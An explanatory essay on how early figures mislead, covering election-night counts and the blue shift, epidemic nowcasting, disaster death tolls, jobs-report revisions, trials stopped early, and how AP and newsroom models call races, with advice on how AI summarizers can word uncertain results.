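This research measures the blue shift from the Thursday morning after the election, and the shift is small. Curiel and colleagues put Biden's national gain after that point at one percentage point in 2020, nearly the same as Hillary Clinton's in 2016. In their other paper, they started 30 hours after each state's polls closed and found a gain of only 0.17 points, though they warn that this measure isn't strictly comparable with the older one. The shift that Foley named is therefore different from the swing of 4 to 9 points that Pantazi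 measured from 9 p.m., and a summarizer that uses one figure to explain the other will be badly wrong about the size.

States also varied widely around these averages. Alaska moved 10.3 points toward Biden after Thursday morning, while New Jersey moved 3.3 points toward Trump. More states shifted toward the Republican than in 2016, some of them substantially.

Curiel and colleagues found that four hours after the polls closed, states that banned early processing of mail ballots had reported about 18 percentage points less of their vote than states that allowed it, after adjusting for the number of mail ballots and the deadline for receiving them. The gap shrank to about 3 points after 48 hours. A longer deadline was also linked to a slower count on election night, which is odd because the ballots that would arrive later in the week weren't there to count yet. The researchers' best guess is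 that a longer deadline lets officials take their time with all the mail ballots.

Part of the shift between the parties occurred because some counties reported more slowly than others. One hour after the polls closed, the counties that Biden won had reported 37.6% of their votes, and the counties that Trump won had reported 28.7%. By the third hour, Trump's counties had reported 70.4% and Biden's 60.6%, and Biden's took about two weeks to catch up.

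The rest came from the order in which ballots were counted within counties. In counties that reported in the first hour, officials had counted 61.6% of Biden's eventual votes and 55.5% of Trump's, probably because they released already processed mail ballots first. By the fourth hour, they had usually counted a larger share of Trump's votes than of Biden's. A forecaster who corrects only for slow cities, or only for mail ballots, would miss part of the bias.

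### How the 2026 count moved

On the morning of November 3, 2026, Pantazi predicted that the first votes "will almost certainly look redder than the final result". The evening's news didn't look much like a red mirage. The Associated Press' *Democrats net Senate wins in Georgia and more as first results arrive* (2026) was online by 8:24 p.m. Eastern. An hour later, The New York Times' *Early races break for Democrats in quest to seize control of Congress* (2026) reported Senate victories in Georgia, North Carolina and New Hampshire, and said Democratic candidates appeared to be outperforming expectations in the early returns. Democrats won control of Congress, as PBS News' *Voters hand control of Congress to Democrats in sharp rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported.

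This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about the gap between the early and the final count. If Democrats are heading for a large enough win, they can lead even in an early count that is several points too Republican. The expectations they were beating may also have been too low. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that surveys predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size, an error unrelated to the order of counting.

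Comparing the national House and Senate totals at 9 p.m. with the certified totals would test the forecast that the early count would be more Republican. No such hour-by-hour comparison for 2026 seems to have appeared yet, so the forecast remains plausible but unconfirmed. The evening does rule out the cruder expectation that Republicans would dominate the early story and Democrats the late one.

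Alaska's 2026 Senate race is easier to follow because the state published its late ballots in batches. The Democrat, Mary Peltola, had led Sullivan in first-choice votes since Election Day (Alaska Beacon, *Peltola extends lead over Sullivan in Alaska’s U.S. Senate race*, 2026). On Monday, November 9, officials added 4,947 ballots and her lead grew (Alaska News, *Peltola's Senate lead grows as Alaska counts nearly 5,000 more ballots*, 2026). Two days later they added another 5,612 and the race tightened (Ruskin and Stone, *Alaska's U.S. Senate, governor's races tighten with new ballot count*, 2026). A summary that treated the first batch as a trend would have misled readers within 48 hours.

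By Saturday, Peltola had 49.94% to Sullivan's 45.96%, with an estimated 97% of the vote counted. She was 157 votes short of the majority that would have avoided a ranked-choice count. But each new ballot raised the number needed for a majority, so Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola closes in on 50% threshold in Alaska Senate race*, estimated that she needed roughly 52% of the remaining votes. Alaska News' *Peltola flips Sullivan's Senate seat* (2026) called the race for her when about 500 ballots were left.

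### The trouble with "red mirage"

Early vote totals tend to make the Republican look too strong in California, and they did so in Pennsylvania after the first hours of the 2020 count. In Ohio, Texas, Nebraska and Kansas, they have instead made the Republican's opponent look too strong. In Michigan in 2024, the totals overstated the Republican's strength at midnight but not at 9 p.m.

Explanations written to prevent confusion about vote counts can mislead readers. In 2020, the swings were dramatic in a few key states, but Curiel and colleagues found that the national shift after election night was about the same as in 2016. The main change they found was a wider spread between states, in both directions. Chandler and Rodriguez link to that report, yet they call 2020 "a perfect example" and write that the swings were "especially heightened" that year.

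A state's own record is a better guide than the slogan. Of the 41 states that Pantazi classified, 28 tilted the same way in all three elections. If the direction were a coin toss each time, about ten would have done so by chance, so most of the consistency is probably real. Some of it is probably chance, and three elections are too few to show in which states.

Records of how past counts unfolded also go out of date. Georgia now requires counties to report their early and mail votes within an hour of the polls closing, which Stewart expected could release 75% to 80% of the state's votes at once. A summarizer that relied on Georgia's slow Democratic climb in 2020 would predict later Democratic gains from ballots that officials had already counted.

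## Early figures in epidemics, disasters, job statistics and medical trials

Health agencies have an easier task than election forecasters. Some case reports come in late every day, so agencies can use past delays to estimate how many are still missing. Forecasters get one new national count every two years, and states may have changed their rules since the last one.

### The false decline at the end of an epidemic chart

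Someone who falls ill on Friday may see a doctor on Saturday, get a test result on Monday and appear in the official figures on Tuesday. According to *Nowcast-It*, a paper on correcting such delays, the lag ranges from several days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. A chart of cases by the day symptoms began is therefore missing cases from the most recent days, and it can show cases falling even while the outbreak is growing.

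Nowcasting corrects this by estimating how many recent cases have yet to be reported. In an invented outbreak, 40% of cases reach the agency on the day symptoms begin, 30% a day later, 20% after two days and 10% after three. By Friday evening, the agency has these figures:

| Symptoms began | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Total so far | Usual share by now | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
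| Monday | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 44 | 33 | 22 | 11 | 110 | 100% | 110 |
| Wednesday | 48 | 36 | 24 | – | 108 | 90% | 120 |
| Thursday | 52 | 39 | – | – | 91 | 70% | 130 |
| Friday | 56 | – | – | – | 56 | 40% | 140 |

New cases have risen by more than a quarter since Tuesday, but a careless summary would report that they have halved. The nowcast, an estimate that allows for late reports, divides each day's total by the share of cases usually reported by then, so Friday's 56 cases become 56 ÷ 0.4 = 140.

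A real agency has to estimate those shares from its own records. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, adapted a method that insurers use for late claims, which compares neighbouring columns of the table. Of the cases from Monday to Thursday, 184 arrived on the same day and 138 a day later, a ratio of 0.75. Friday had 56 same-day cases, so about 42 more should arrive on Saturday. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers ran the method on past dates, using only the data available at the time, and checked how far the results were from the later figures. The nowcasts improved on the unadjusted data for German COVID-19 hospitalisations and British norovirus cases.

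The method relies on delays staying the same. If a faster laboratory system had raised Friday's same-day share to 50%, the true figure would be 112, and the nowcast of 140 would show a rise when cases had fallen. According to Johnson and colleagues, most agencies that could use nowcasting instead publish uncorrected figures or leave out the latest days. Leaving out those days avoids the false decline but loses the newest information.

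Recent days look low only if the chart dates cases by when they happened. Many daily bulletins instead count all reports that arrived that day, including reports of older cases. In a shrinking epidemic, that can make the day's figure too high, as *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025) points out. An AI summarizer therefore has to identify which date a chart uses before it can tell whether recent figures are too low or too high.

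### Why early fatality rates can be too low or too high

The simplest fatality rate divides deaths so far by diagnosed cases so far. It tends to be too low in a growing epidemic because most patients have only recently fallen ill, and some of them will die later. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* puts the lag between first symptoms and a known outcome at up to two or three weeks.

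*Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* gives a formula for the size of this error. If cases grow at a rate r per day and the time from symptoms to death is exponentially distributed with an average of T days, the simple rate is 1 ÷ (1 + rT) times the true one. If cases double every week (r is about 0.099) and the average delay is 14 days, the simple rate is 42% of the true one, so a disease that kills 5% of diagnosed patients appears to kill 2.1%. In Hong Kong's 2003 SARS outbreak, 302 of 1,755 patients died, or 17.2%. Correcting for the delay gave an estimate of 18.1% for March 27, close to the final figure, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.5% to 28.1%.

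Missed mild cases make the early fatality rate too high. People with severe symptoms are more likely to seek care and get tested, so the early data contain too many of the patients most likely to die. *Assessing the age- and gender-dependence of the severity and case fatality rates* warns that this may have inflated simple estimates for COVID-19 in Spain. *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020* estimated the risk of death at about 1% in less affected areas and as high as 12% at the epicentre. It recommends blood surveys, which can detect undiagnosed past infections.

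Both errors can affect the same figure. Suppose 1,000 people are infected and ten will eventually die. Doctors have diagnosed the 200 sickest, including all ten, and four have died so far. Dividing deaths by diagnoses gives a rate of 2%. That is twice the eventual death rate among everyone infected, which is 1%, but less than half the eventual rate among diagnosed patients, which is 5%.

### Counting the dead and the missing

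On July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas. The following Tuesday, Governor Greg Abbott said that 161 people were missing there and that the flood's death toll had reached 109, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas officials say more than 160 people still missing from floods* (2025). A careless summary might have combined the two figures into 270 feared dead.

AP's *Officials say 3 people still missing from deadly July 4 Texas floods* (2025) reported that only three people were still missing by July 19. The death toll was 107 in Kerr County and at least 135 across Texas, according to AP's *3 people are still missing from deadly July 4 floods* (2025). Officials had found that many people listed as missing were safe. Texas Public Radio (2025) reported that the area's camps and summer homes had been full of unregistered guests over the holiday, which presumably made it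 hard to tell who had been there.

Confirmed deaths usually rise as searchers find more bodies, and identifying the bodies can also raise the count. After the Wang Fuk Court fire in Hong Kong in late 2025, DNA tests showed that officials had counted two bodies as one (Yung, 2025, *Tai Po death toll rises to 160 on DNA testing*). The final toll, announced in January 2026, was 168 (CP24, 2026, *Final death toll from Hong Kong fire put at 168*).

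The number of missing people is less predictable. After a flood in Nepal on August 26, 2026, it rose from 5,179 to 6,150 in a day as the disaster authority collected and checked lists from district offices, according to AFP's *Nepal raises flood missing toll by nearly 1,000 people to 6,150* (2026). In Texas, the list shrank to almost nothing within weeks. In Nepal, the government declared 3,915 missing people dead on December 3, equal to nearly two thirds of the number it had listed as missing in mid-September.

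Declaring 3,915 missing people dead brought Nepal's flood toll to 5,366, including 1,451 deaths already confirmed, according to IANS's *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August floods* (2026). The toll nearly quadrupled in a day because of this legal decision, which an October law allowed after 45 days. An AI summarizer that compared the two totals without knowing this could report thousands of new deaths. Even AFP's *Nepal death toll jumps to 3,915 from August flood* (2026) mistook the number added for the total in its headline, while AFP's *Nepal death toll jumps to 5,366 in August flood* (2026) gave the correct total.

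Specialists can sometimes estimate deaths without relying on the early toll. The US Geological Survey's PAGER system does this for earthquakes, using the strength of the shaking and the number of people exposed. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes PAGER's output as probabilities, available in near real time. Lists of the missing, however, seem to require checking names. Nepal's authority twice published its lists for seven days and invited objections before the declaration.

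### Job figures and the dismissal of August 2025

Every month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 121,000 employers to estimate how many jobs the US economy gained or lost. It publishes a first estimate within weeks and revises it twice as late replies arrive. In 2024, an average of 60.4% of participating employers replied in time for the first estimate and 89% in time for the second, according to Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025). BLS also recalculates its seasonal adjustments, which remove regular patterns such as holiday hiring. Once a year it checks the survey against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employees.

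Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down. Upward and downward revisions have nearly cancelled out, leaving an average change of +8,000. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) also included the later annual revisions and found that the middle half of all revisions since 1980 fell between −58,000 and +67,000. It tested for a lasting change in the pattern of revisions and found none.

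Most revisions to job figures look like noise, but they can run in one direction for a year or more. In the BLS records, 11 of the 12 revisions for 2021 were upward. For 2025, all ten months with both a first and a third estimate were revised downward. The Upjohn Institute's *Payroll employment revisions indicate a slowing labor market* notes that large downward revisions have often come when the job market was shrinking. The order in which employers reply may also contribute a little to these runs. BLS researchers found that government employers often reply late, but they found no consistent pattern among the private employers that do.

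On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported 73,000 new jobs for July. It also cut its May figure from 144,000 to 19,000 and its June figure from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) called these revisions "larger than normal". Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump ordered the firing of the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025), Trump wrote that the numbers "were RIGGED" to make Republicans look bad. He had no evidence for this, and the revisions had ordinary explanations.

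The FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared the figures before and after seasonal adjustment. It attributed 182,000 of the 258,000 jobs to late replies and the other 76,000 to new seasonal adjustments. Michael Horrigan, who worked at BLS for 33 years, traced about 40% of the June revision to late reports from state and local education. Horrigan (2025), in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, also found that June's cut was the largest since 2003 outside the pandemic. Later data supported the cut. The final survey estimate for June was even lower, a loss of 13,000 jobs, while July's disputed gain of 73,000 ended at 72,000.

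A year later, the Senate confirmed a permanent successor, the BLS economist Brett Matsumoto, by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026). The first estimate for November 2026, published on December 4, was a loss of 6,000 jobs. Revell (2026), in *US economy unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, presented this as a decline, while BLS described employment as "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). The BLS wording is better, since 6,000 is less than an eighth of a typical revision. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that the figure could easily turn positive.

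PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected roughly 90,000 new jobs. The gap between that forecast and the first estimate was arguably the larger news. It is well above the usual revision, so a summary could reasonably describe hiring as weaker than expected without claiming that employment fell.

### Trials that stop early

A randomised medical trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or a comparison group. Phillips, Pallapothu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stopping Trials Early for Benefit* that a monitoring committee usually examines the results at planned points during the trial and can recommend stopping for harm, for lack of effect or for benefit. Stopping for benefit lets the comparison group have the treatment sooner, but the result then leaves out the outcomes that would have followed.

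Each extra look at a trial's data raises the risk of finding an impressive result by chance. Researchers commonly call a result significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from no effect, which happens 5% of the time with a useless treatment. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result passes that threshold, the risk of a false positive rises to about 14%. A stopping boundary sets a higher threshold for the early looks. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 4.56 standard errors at the first of five looks, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, which keeps the overall risk at 5%.

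The boundary limits false alarms, but a trial that stops early can still exaggerate a real benefit. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 20% to 16%, and researchers plan to enrol 500 patients in each group. At the second look, with 200 patients in each, they can stop the trial only if the gap in death rates is around 12 points, for example 49 deaths against 24, which is about three times the true gap. A summary saying "The drug halved deaths and worked so well that doctors stopped the trial" would match the trial's results but overstate the effect of the drug, which prevents one death in five.

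*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues) compared trials that stopped early with trials of the same question that did not. A later review of the evidence, *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (Bassler, Montori and colleagues, 2013), concluded that early-stopped trials overestimate effects on average, sometimes by a lot, especially when few events have occurred. The usual remedy is to combine the result with those of other trials. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues showed that this can give an essentially unbiased estimate even if some of the trials had stopping rules.

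Stopping boundaries allow for chance variation around an effect that stays the same throughout the trial. Because of randomisation, both groups enrol patients in the same order, so taking the sickest first doesn't by itself favour either treatment. But stopping boundaries don't correct for an effect that changes over time. An operation might cause deaths in the first month but prevent more deaths over five years, and an early analysis would include the harm but miss the benefit.

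An election count lacks even the randomisation that protects a medical trial. In the invented election, the Republican loses despite a lead after the first 60,000 Election Day ballots that exceeds the strictest O'Brien–Fleming threshold by a factor of six.

### Known direction, unknown direction and noise

An AI summarizer needs a different sentence depending on what past data show about the error.

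| Error | Examples | Suitable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Known direction | Latest days in a chart of cases by symptom date; confirmed disaster deaths; benefits in trials that stopped early; votes in states with a consistent early tilt | "Figures for the last three days are incomplete and will probably rise." |
| Unknown direction | Early fatality rates; lists of missing people; votes in states with no consistent tilt | "Officials list 161 people as missing, and that number could rise or fall as they check it." |
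| Noise | Small monthly changes in employment | "Employment was little changed in November." |

If an early figure is known to be off in a particular direction, the summarizer has good reason to tell readers which way it will probably move. If the direction is unknown, the summarizer can still name what is missing, such as undiagnosed mild cases or unchecked names. Neither is needed if the error is just noise, because past revisions show how large a change has to be before it is worth reporting.

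Job figures don't always belong in the last row, because after several consecutive downward revisions, another is somewhat more likely. A summary could mention the recent pattern but shouldn't present it as certain to continue, since six of the revisions for 2024 were up and six were down.

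## Tallies, projections and race calls

Partway through a count, "Who is winning?" can have two correct answers. Suppose officials in the invented election have counted all 600,000 Election Day votes and the first 50,000 mail ballots. The Republican leads by 353,500 votes to 296,500. But 350,000 mail ballots are outstanding, and the Democrat has won 65% of those counted so far. If the remaining mail ballots split the same way, the Democrat will win by 48,000 votes.

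"The Republican is winning" could refer to the current count or to the likely result. Readers may even take it to mean that someone has declared a winner. The table separates four statements that are easy to confuse in a summary.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | In the invented election at this point |
|---|---|---|
| "A has more votes so far" | The latest official totals | True of the Republican |
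| "A is likely to win" | An estimate of how many ballots are outstanding and how they will split | True of the Democrat |
| "X has declared A the winner" | A published race call from X | True of nobody |
| "Officials have certified A's win" | The signed official results | True of nobody, probably for weeks |

The source of a race call matters because news organisations call races at different times. According to Decision Desk HQ's *Election Night 2024 By The Numbers* (2024), the company called the presidency for Donald Trump at 1:22 a.m. and Fox News followed at 1:46. AP, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC waited until about 5:30. For more than four hours, a chatbot could have found one reliable source that had declared a winner and another that had not.

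Candidates sometimes declare victory, but that is not evidence about the outstanding ballots. A concession is better evidence but not proof, since the candidate can take it back. The Associated Press may consider a concession but still checks whether the trailing candidate can catch up, according to its *How the AP calls election winners and why it matters*.

The same distinctions apply to control of Congress. AP announces that a party has won the House only after calling 218 individual seats for it, and does not use a national model to announce the result earlier. Another organisation may project a majority while many seats are still uncalled. "Democrats are projected to win the House" and "Democrats have won the House" can therefore appear hours or days apart.

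### Can the trailing candidate catch up?

AP's race callers ask whether the trailing candidates can still catch the leader, and call the race only when the answer is clearly no. In a two-candidate race, the trailing candidate needs half of the outstanding ballots to keep pace, plus enough extra to erase the lead:

share needed to draw level = ½ + lead ÷ (2 × outstanding ballots)

In the invented election, the Democrat needs ½ + 57,000 ÷ 700,000, or 58.1%, of the 350,000 outstanding ballots. That is 203,500 ballots, which would bring the Democrat to exactly 500,000 votes. The table shows the same election as officials count more of the mail, assuming the mail keeps splitting 65 to 35.

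| Ballots counted | Leader | Outstanding | Trailing candidate needs | Trailing candidate's share of the mail so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650,000 (65%) | Republican by 57,000 | 350,000 | 58.1% | 65% |
| 800,000 (80%) | Republican by 12,000 | 200,000 | 53.0% | 65% |
| 900,000 (90%) | Democrat by 18,000 | 100,000 | 59.0% | 35% |
| 970,000 (97%) | Democrat by 39,000 | 30,000 | More than 100% | 35% |

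With 65% of the ballots counted, the Republican leads but will probably lose, because the Democrat needs a smaller share of the remaining mail ballots than the Democrat has been winning. At 90%, the Democrat leads, and the Republican would need 59% of the remaining ballots after winning 35% of that type so far. A careful race caller might call the election at that point. At 97%, the lead is larger than the number of ballots left, so the call no longer depends on an estimate of how people voted.

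The calculation depends on estimates of how many mail ballots are left and how they will split, and both can be wrong. If the mail keeps splitting 65 to 35, every 100 ballots cut the Republican's lead by 30, so the Democrat needs only 190,000 of the expected 350,000 ballots. If all 350,000 arrive, the Democrat's share of them can fall almost seven points before the Republican wins. But smaller errors in both estimates could together give the Republican the win. If only 250,000 ballots are left and they split 60 to 40, they cut the lead by 50,000, which is not enough for the Democrat.

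Many counties don't publish the number of outstanding ballots, so AP often has to estimate it. Newsday explains that AP updates its estimate of total turnout during the night as new turnout figures and results come in. The percentage of the expected vote counted can therefore fall even as officials count more ballots.

### What AP means by "no path to victory"

A strict test would call a race only if the leader would still win with every outstanding ballot going to the trailing candidate. *Identifying Possible Winners in Ranked Choice Voting Elections with Outstanding Ballots* (Jelvani and Marian, 2022) applied such a test to ranked-choice elections. These are harder to settle because a few late ballots can change which candidate officials eliminate first, and therefore where that candidate's votes go. The paper's algorithm searches the possible orders of elimination and discards those that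 the outstanding ballots could not produce. On election-night data from New York City's 2021 primaries, it left only one possible winner in roughly two fifths of the contests with three or more candidates.

AP's rule is looser than that. AP can call some lopsided races as soon as the polls close, but never a competitive one (PBS News, 2024). "No path to victory" therefore means no realistic path, given everything AP knows about the state.

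*How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (Sweedler, 2025) explains that the analysts look at how many ballots remain, where they are, whether voters cast them by mail or in person, and which type the state counts first. If the state counts mail ballots first and the Republican already leads, the Republican may be heading for a comfortable win.

Any race call made before the last ballot is counted involves some prediction, in the ordinary sense of the word, although Sweedler writes that AP's race calls "are not predictions" and Associated Press' *How we declare winners* says that AP does not make projections. AP estimates turnout and how the remaining voters are likely to have voted, just as a projection model does. A race call differs in how much evidence AP requires and in being decided by people rather than a formula. Shepherd's *How the BDN calls races* (2026) says that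 people also make the calls at the Bangor Daily News in Maine, and only when they are more than 99% certain.

AP also distinguishes two kinds of uncalled race. A race is "too early to call" while officials are still counting regular ballots, however small the margin. It is "too close to call" if it still has no clear winner when only provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots remain. The invented election is too early to call with 65% counted. Describing it as "too close to call" in a summary would wrongly suggest that the count was nearly over.

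AP may decline to call a race if the margin is below half a percentage point. It sometimes calls a race that is likely to go to a recount, because recounts change few votes. Of more than 30 statewide recounts since 2000, only three changed the winner, and all three races were decided by hundreds of votes. In Wisconsin in 2020, Joe Biden led by less than one percentage point but by more than 20,000 votes, so AP called the state. A recount in the state's two largest counties then added 87 votes to his lead.

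### How often AP is right

The Associated Press (AP) was right in every race it called for president, governor, Senate and House in 2024, and 99.9% accurate across all its calls, according to its *Our role in U.S. Elections*. AP's *For the US election, the AP performs the world's single largest act* reports that it also made no errors in the same top races in 2020. In the 2024 primaries, AP called more than 2,500 contested races and got two wrong, both for state legislatures. In one of them, election officials had reported incorrect results, which AP says has historically been the main cause of its errors.

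These are AP's own figures, but wrong calls in major races are hard to hide. A more serious limitation is that most races aren't close. If 4,500 of 5,000 contests are easy, an organisation could get five of the other 500 wrong and still be 99.9% accurate overall. The record is strong evidence that an AP call is reliable, but it doesn't give the error rate for close races, where people most want to know the winner.

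### From key precincts to the Post's model

Television networks began using computers to project results in 1952, when CBS used a UNIVAC and a regression model by the statistician Max Woodbury. By 1960, the three major networks were relying on "key" precincts. They chose these precincts in different ways and tried to get their results early. *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* describes the more ambitious system that the statistician John Tukey and his team built for NBC from 1962.

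Tukey's team started with a base value for each place, taken from past results and the opinions of political scientists. As returns arrived, the team measured the swing, the difference between the new result and the base. It combined precinct figures into county figures, and those into a state estimate. Choosing the base meant judging which past election most resembled the current one.

Some counties had reported hardly any votes, so the team relied partly on results from elsewhere, which Tukey called "borrowing strength". Suppose the first precinct in a county swings six points toward the Democrats, while the state has swung two. One precinct is weak evidence, so the county's estimated swing might be three points. If ten more precincts also swing by six, the estimate moves most of the way to six.

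The team needed one model for the swing and another for turnout, and turnout was harder to project. A forecaster who knows that a city will vote 70% Democratic can still get the state wrong by expecting 300,000 voters in the city instead of 400,000.

The Washington Post's model also started with turnout, estimating it in each precinct before the election and updating the remaining estimates as precincts reported (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020). During the 2020 Democratic primary in Texas, Bernie Sanders led the count for the first half of the night, but the model showed the newsroom that Joe Biden had an edge among the uncounted ballots, and Biden won. For that year's general election, the Post chose to show readers estimates of the outstanding vote without predicting a winner, according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). It also planned to turn the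 analysis into audio updates with Heliograf, its in-house AI tool, which made Heliograf an early AI summarizer that used modelled results as well as the running total.

### How the Post turned early results into a range

The model the Post used in November 2020 compared each county's new result with its result in a past election, then used demographic data to explain the difference. For example, if counties with many college graduates had shifted four points toward the Democrats, the model would predict a similar shift in unreported counties with many graduates.

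The Post used quantile regression, which estimates points in the range of likely results for each county, rather than the single average prediction that ordinary regression gives. The 90th quantile, for instance, is the value that the result should fall below 90% of the time (Stanford News, 2021). The range between the 5th and 95th quantiles should contain the result nine times in ten.

Such ranges are often too narrow because a model tends to fit the counties it learned from better than new ones. Conformal prediction corrects this by testing the ranges on counties with known results. Suppose the model's makers set aside 100 reported counties, and only 80 of the results fall inside the predicted ranges. If adding two points at each end would capture 90 of them, the method widens the ranges for counties that haven't reported by the same amount, so a predicted range of 40% to 46% becomes 38%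 to 48%.

The Post's team later judged this model unstable and rebuilt it. *Election modeling in 2024*, by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, describes a version that combines two predictions.

One prediction comes from counties that have finished counting. The model uses each county's previous margin, racial composition and education levels to predict its new margin and change in turnout. Early in the night, it may have only about 250 finished counties to learn from, and some of the incoming data may contain errors. The model therefore uses ridge regression, which limits how much any one characteristic can affect the prediction.

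The other prediction comes from counties that have nearly finished. If the last ballots in a state tend to favour one party, the margin with 90% of votes counted will differ from the final margin by a similar amount in many of its counties. The model estimates this late shift within the state and corrects for it. Cherian and colleagues give Pennsylvania in 2020 and California in 2018 as examples of how state voting rules can produce such shifts.

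The model then gives more weight to whichever prediction has been more accurate. Suppose the prediction from finished counties typically misses by three points and the one from nearly finished counties by one point. The weights are inversely proportional to the squares of these errors, nine and one, so the model gives the second prediction 90% of the weight. If the first prediction has the Democrat ahead by 6 points and the second by 2, the combined estimate is a lead of 2.4 points.

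The model estimates a state's margin by adding up its county estimates, weighted by expected turnout. If the county estimates all miss in the same direction, the state estimate can be off by much more than the counties' separate ranges suggest, so the model also simulates many possible sets of errors. The resulting range is meant to contain the final state margin about 90% of the time.

The New York Times publishes its projection as a "needle", a gauge that points toward the likely winner according to its model, alongside an estimate of the final margin. Like the Post's model, it compares early results with what the modellers expected from each place. In 2020, the Times ran it only for Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, where it expected detailed data on the types of ballots counted. In 2024, it ran a needle for the whole presidential race. The needle is meant to respond to results that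 differ from expectations, so if a red mirage went exactly as expected, the Republican's lead would disappear while the needle hardly moved. A summarizer therefore shouldn't describe the needle's movements as candidates gaining or losing votes.

### When the missing places are different

All these models use places that have reported to predict places that haven't. Hochreiter and Waldhauser (2012), in *Evolving Accuracy*, state the underlying assumption that any trend in the declared polling stations will also apply to the rest. Their test case was a 2010 election in the Austrian province of Styria, which has many small rural communities and one large city, Graz. They simulated a moment when about 63% of the constituencies had reported but these contained only 10% of the electorate, so describing the count as "63% of areas reporting" would be very misleading.

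They dealt with the problem by grouping constituencies that had changed in similar ways, so that a village's results would mainly be used to predict those of other villages. This works only if every group includes some places that report early. If no large city has reported, no grouping can show how large cities have voted this time.

Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on a similar condition called exchangeability. Roughly, this means that every reporting order is equally likely, so the counties that have reported are a fair guide to the rest. But on election night, small rural counties tend to finish before large urban ones, and eastern counties before western ones.

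*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) tested the effect of reporting order by recreating the core of the Post's 2020 method for about 3,000 counties and revealing the results from east to west, in random order within each time zone. The method's predicted ranges should have contained 90% of the county results throughout, but the actual share fell sharply when the count moved into a new time zone.

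The researchers then adjusted the ranges after each result, widening the next ones if a county fell outside its range and narrowing them slightly if it fell inside. With a 90% target, a miss changes the width setting nine times as much as a hit, so the changes balance out when one result in ten is a miss. With this adjustment, the share of counties inside their ranges stayed close to 90% throughout the simulated night.

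However, the method can adapt only after its predictions for some counties have already been wrong. The researchers also note that it needs results to arrive one at a time, whereas real results often arrive in large batches. The simulation did not use the true reporting order, which depends on county size as well as time zone. The study shows that a biased order can make the Post's original intervals unreliable, but not that the adjustment would have fixed them on election night.

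Past elections don't fully solve the problem either, because voting habits change. According to AP-NORC (2025), the share of voters who voted early or by mail rose from 40% in 2018 to 72% in 2020, fell to 52% in 2022 and rose to 62% in 2024. A model of the 2022 mail vote based on 2020 would have relied on data from an unusual pandemic year. Trussler (2023), in teaching material for NBC's decision desk, tells analysts to know their model's assumptions "and why they are almost certainly wrong".

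### What 99.5% confidence meant in Bihar

A stated probability can be very misleading, as with the model for the 2020 state election in Bihar, which treated the counting order as random. To be called the winner of a seat, a candidate needed a 99.5% chance of winning and a predicted margin of at least 5% of the remaining votes. Deb and colleagues based this rule, including the 99.5% threshold, partly on NBC's.

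If those probabilities had been accurate, no more than about one of the model's 241 calls should have been wrong. Instead, 14 were wrong, or nearly 6%, so the model's "99.5%" was closer to 94%. An AI summarizer that repeated the stated figure would have greatly overstated how reliable the calls were.

Most of the problems were in close seats. Among the 23 seats with final margins under 2,000 votes, the model called 16 correctly and five wrongly, and made no call in two. It called all 83 seats with margins above 20,000 correctly.

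Shuffling the rounds corrected the call in Baisi, so the researchers concluded that the real counting order was quite possibly not random. They did not know which areas each round came from, and they suggest that a better model with that information could have made fewer mistakes.

Waiting for more votes removes this kind of error slowly. When Deb and colleagues let the model make calls with 30% of the votes counted, it got 216 seats right, and when it had to wait for half, it got 227, or 11 more. For the seats it still got wrong, knowing where the uncounted votes were would probably have helped more than another few rounds from the same places.

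### Florida, 2000

On election night in 2000, the television networks wrongly called Florida for Al Gore, then called it too soon for George W. Bush. They shared exit polls and vote counts through a consortium, Voter News Service, so an error in its data could mislead all of them at once.

Shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern on election night in 2000, the networks called Florida for Gore. Polls were still open in the western Panhandle, which is in a different time zone and leans Republican. The exit poll had overstated Gore's support, and the model used by the networks' polling consortium had allowed for too few absentee ballots, which favoured Bush. The networks withdrew the call about two hours later.

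Soon after 2 a.m., the networks called Florida, and with it the presidency, for Bush, who appeared to lead by about 50,000 votes. Part of that lead was false, because a computer error in Volusia County had subtracted more than 16,000 votes from Gore. The consortium had also badly underestimated the number of ballots left. A candidate trailing by 50,000 votes needs 64% of the remaining ballots to tie if 180,000 are left, but only 57% if there are actually 360,000. The networks withdrew this call too, and after recounts and a Supreme Court ruling, Bush's official margin was 537 votes.

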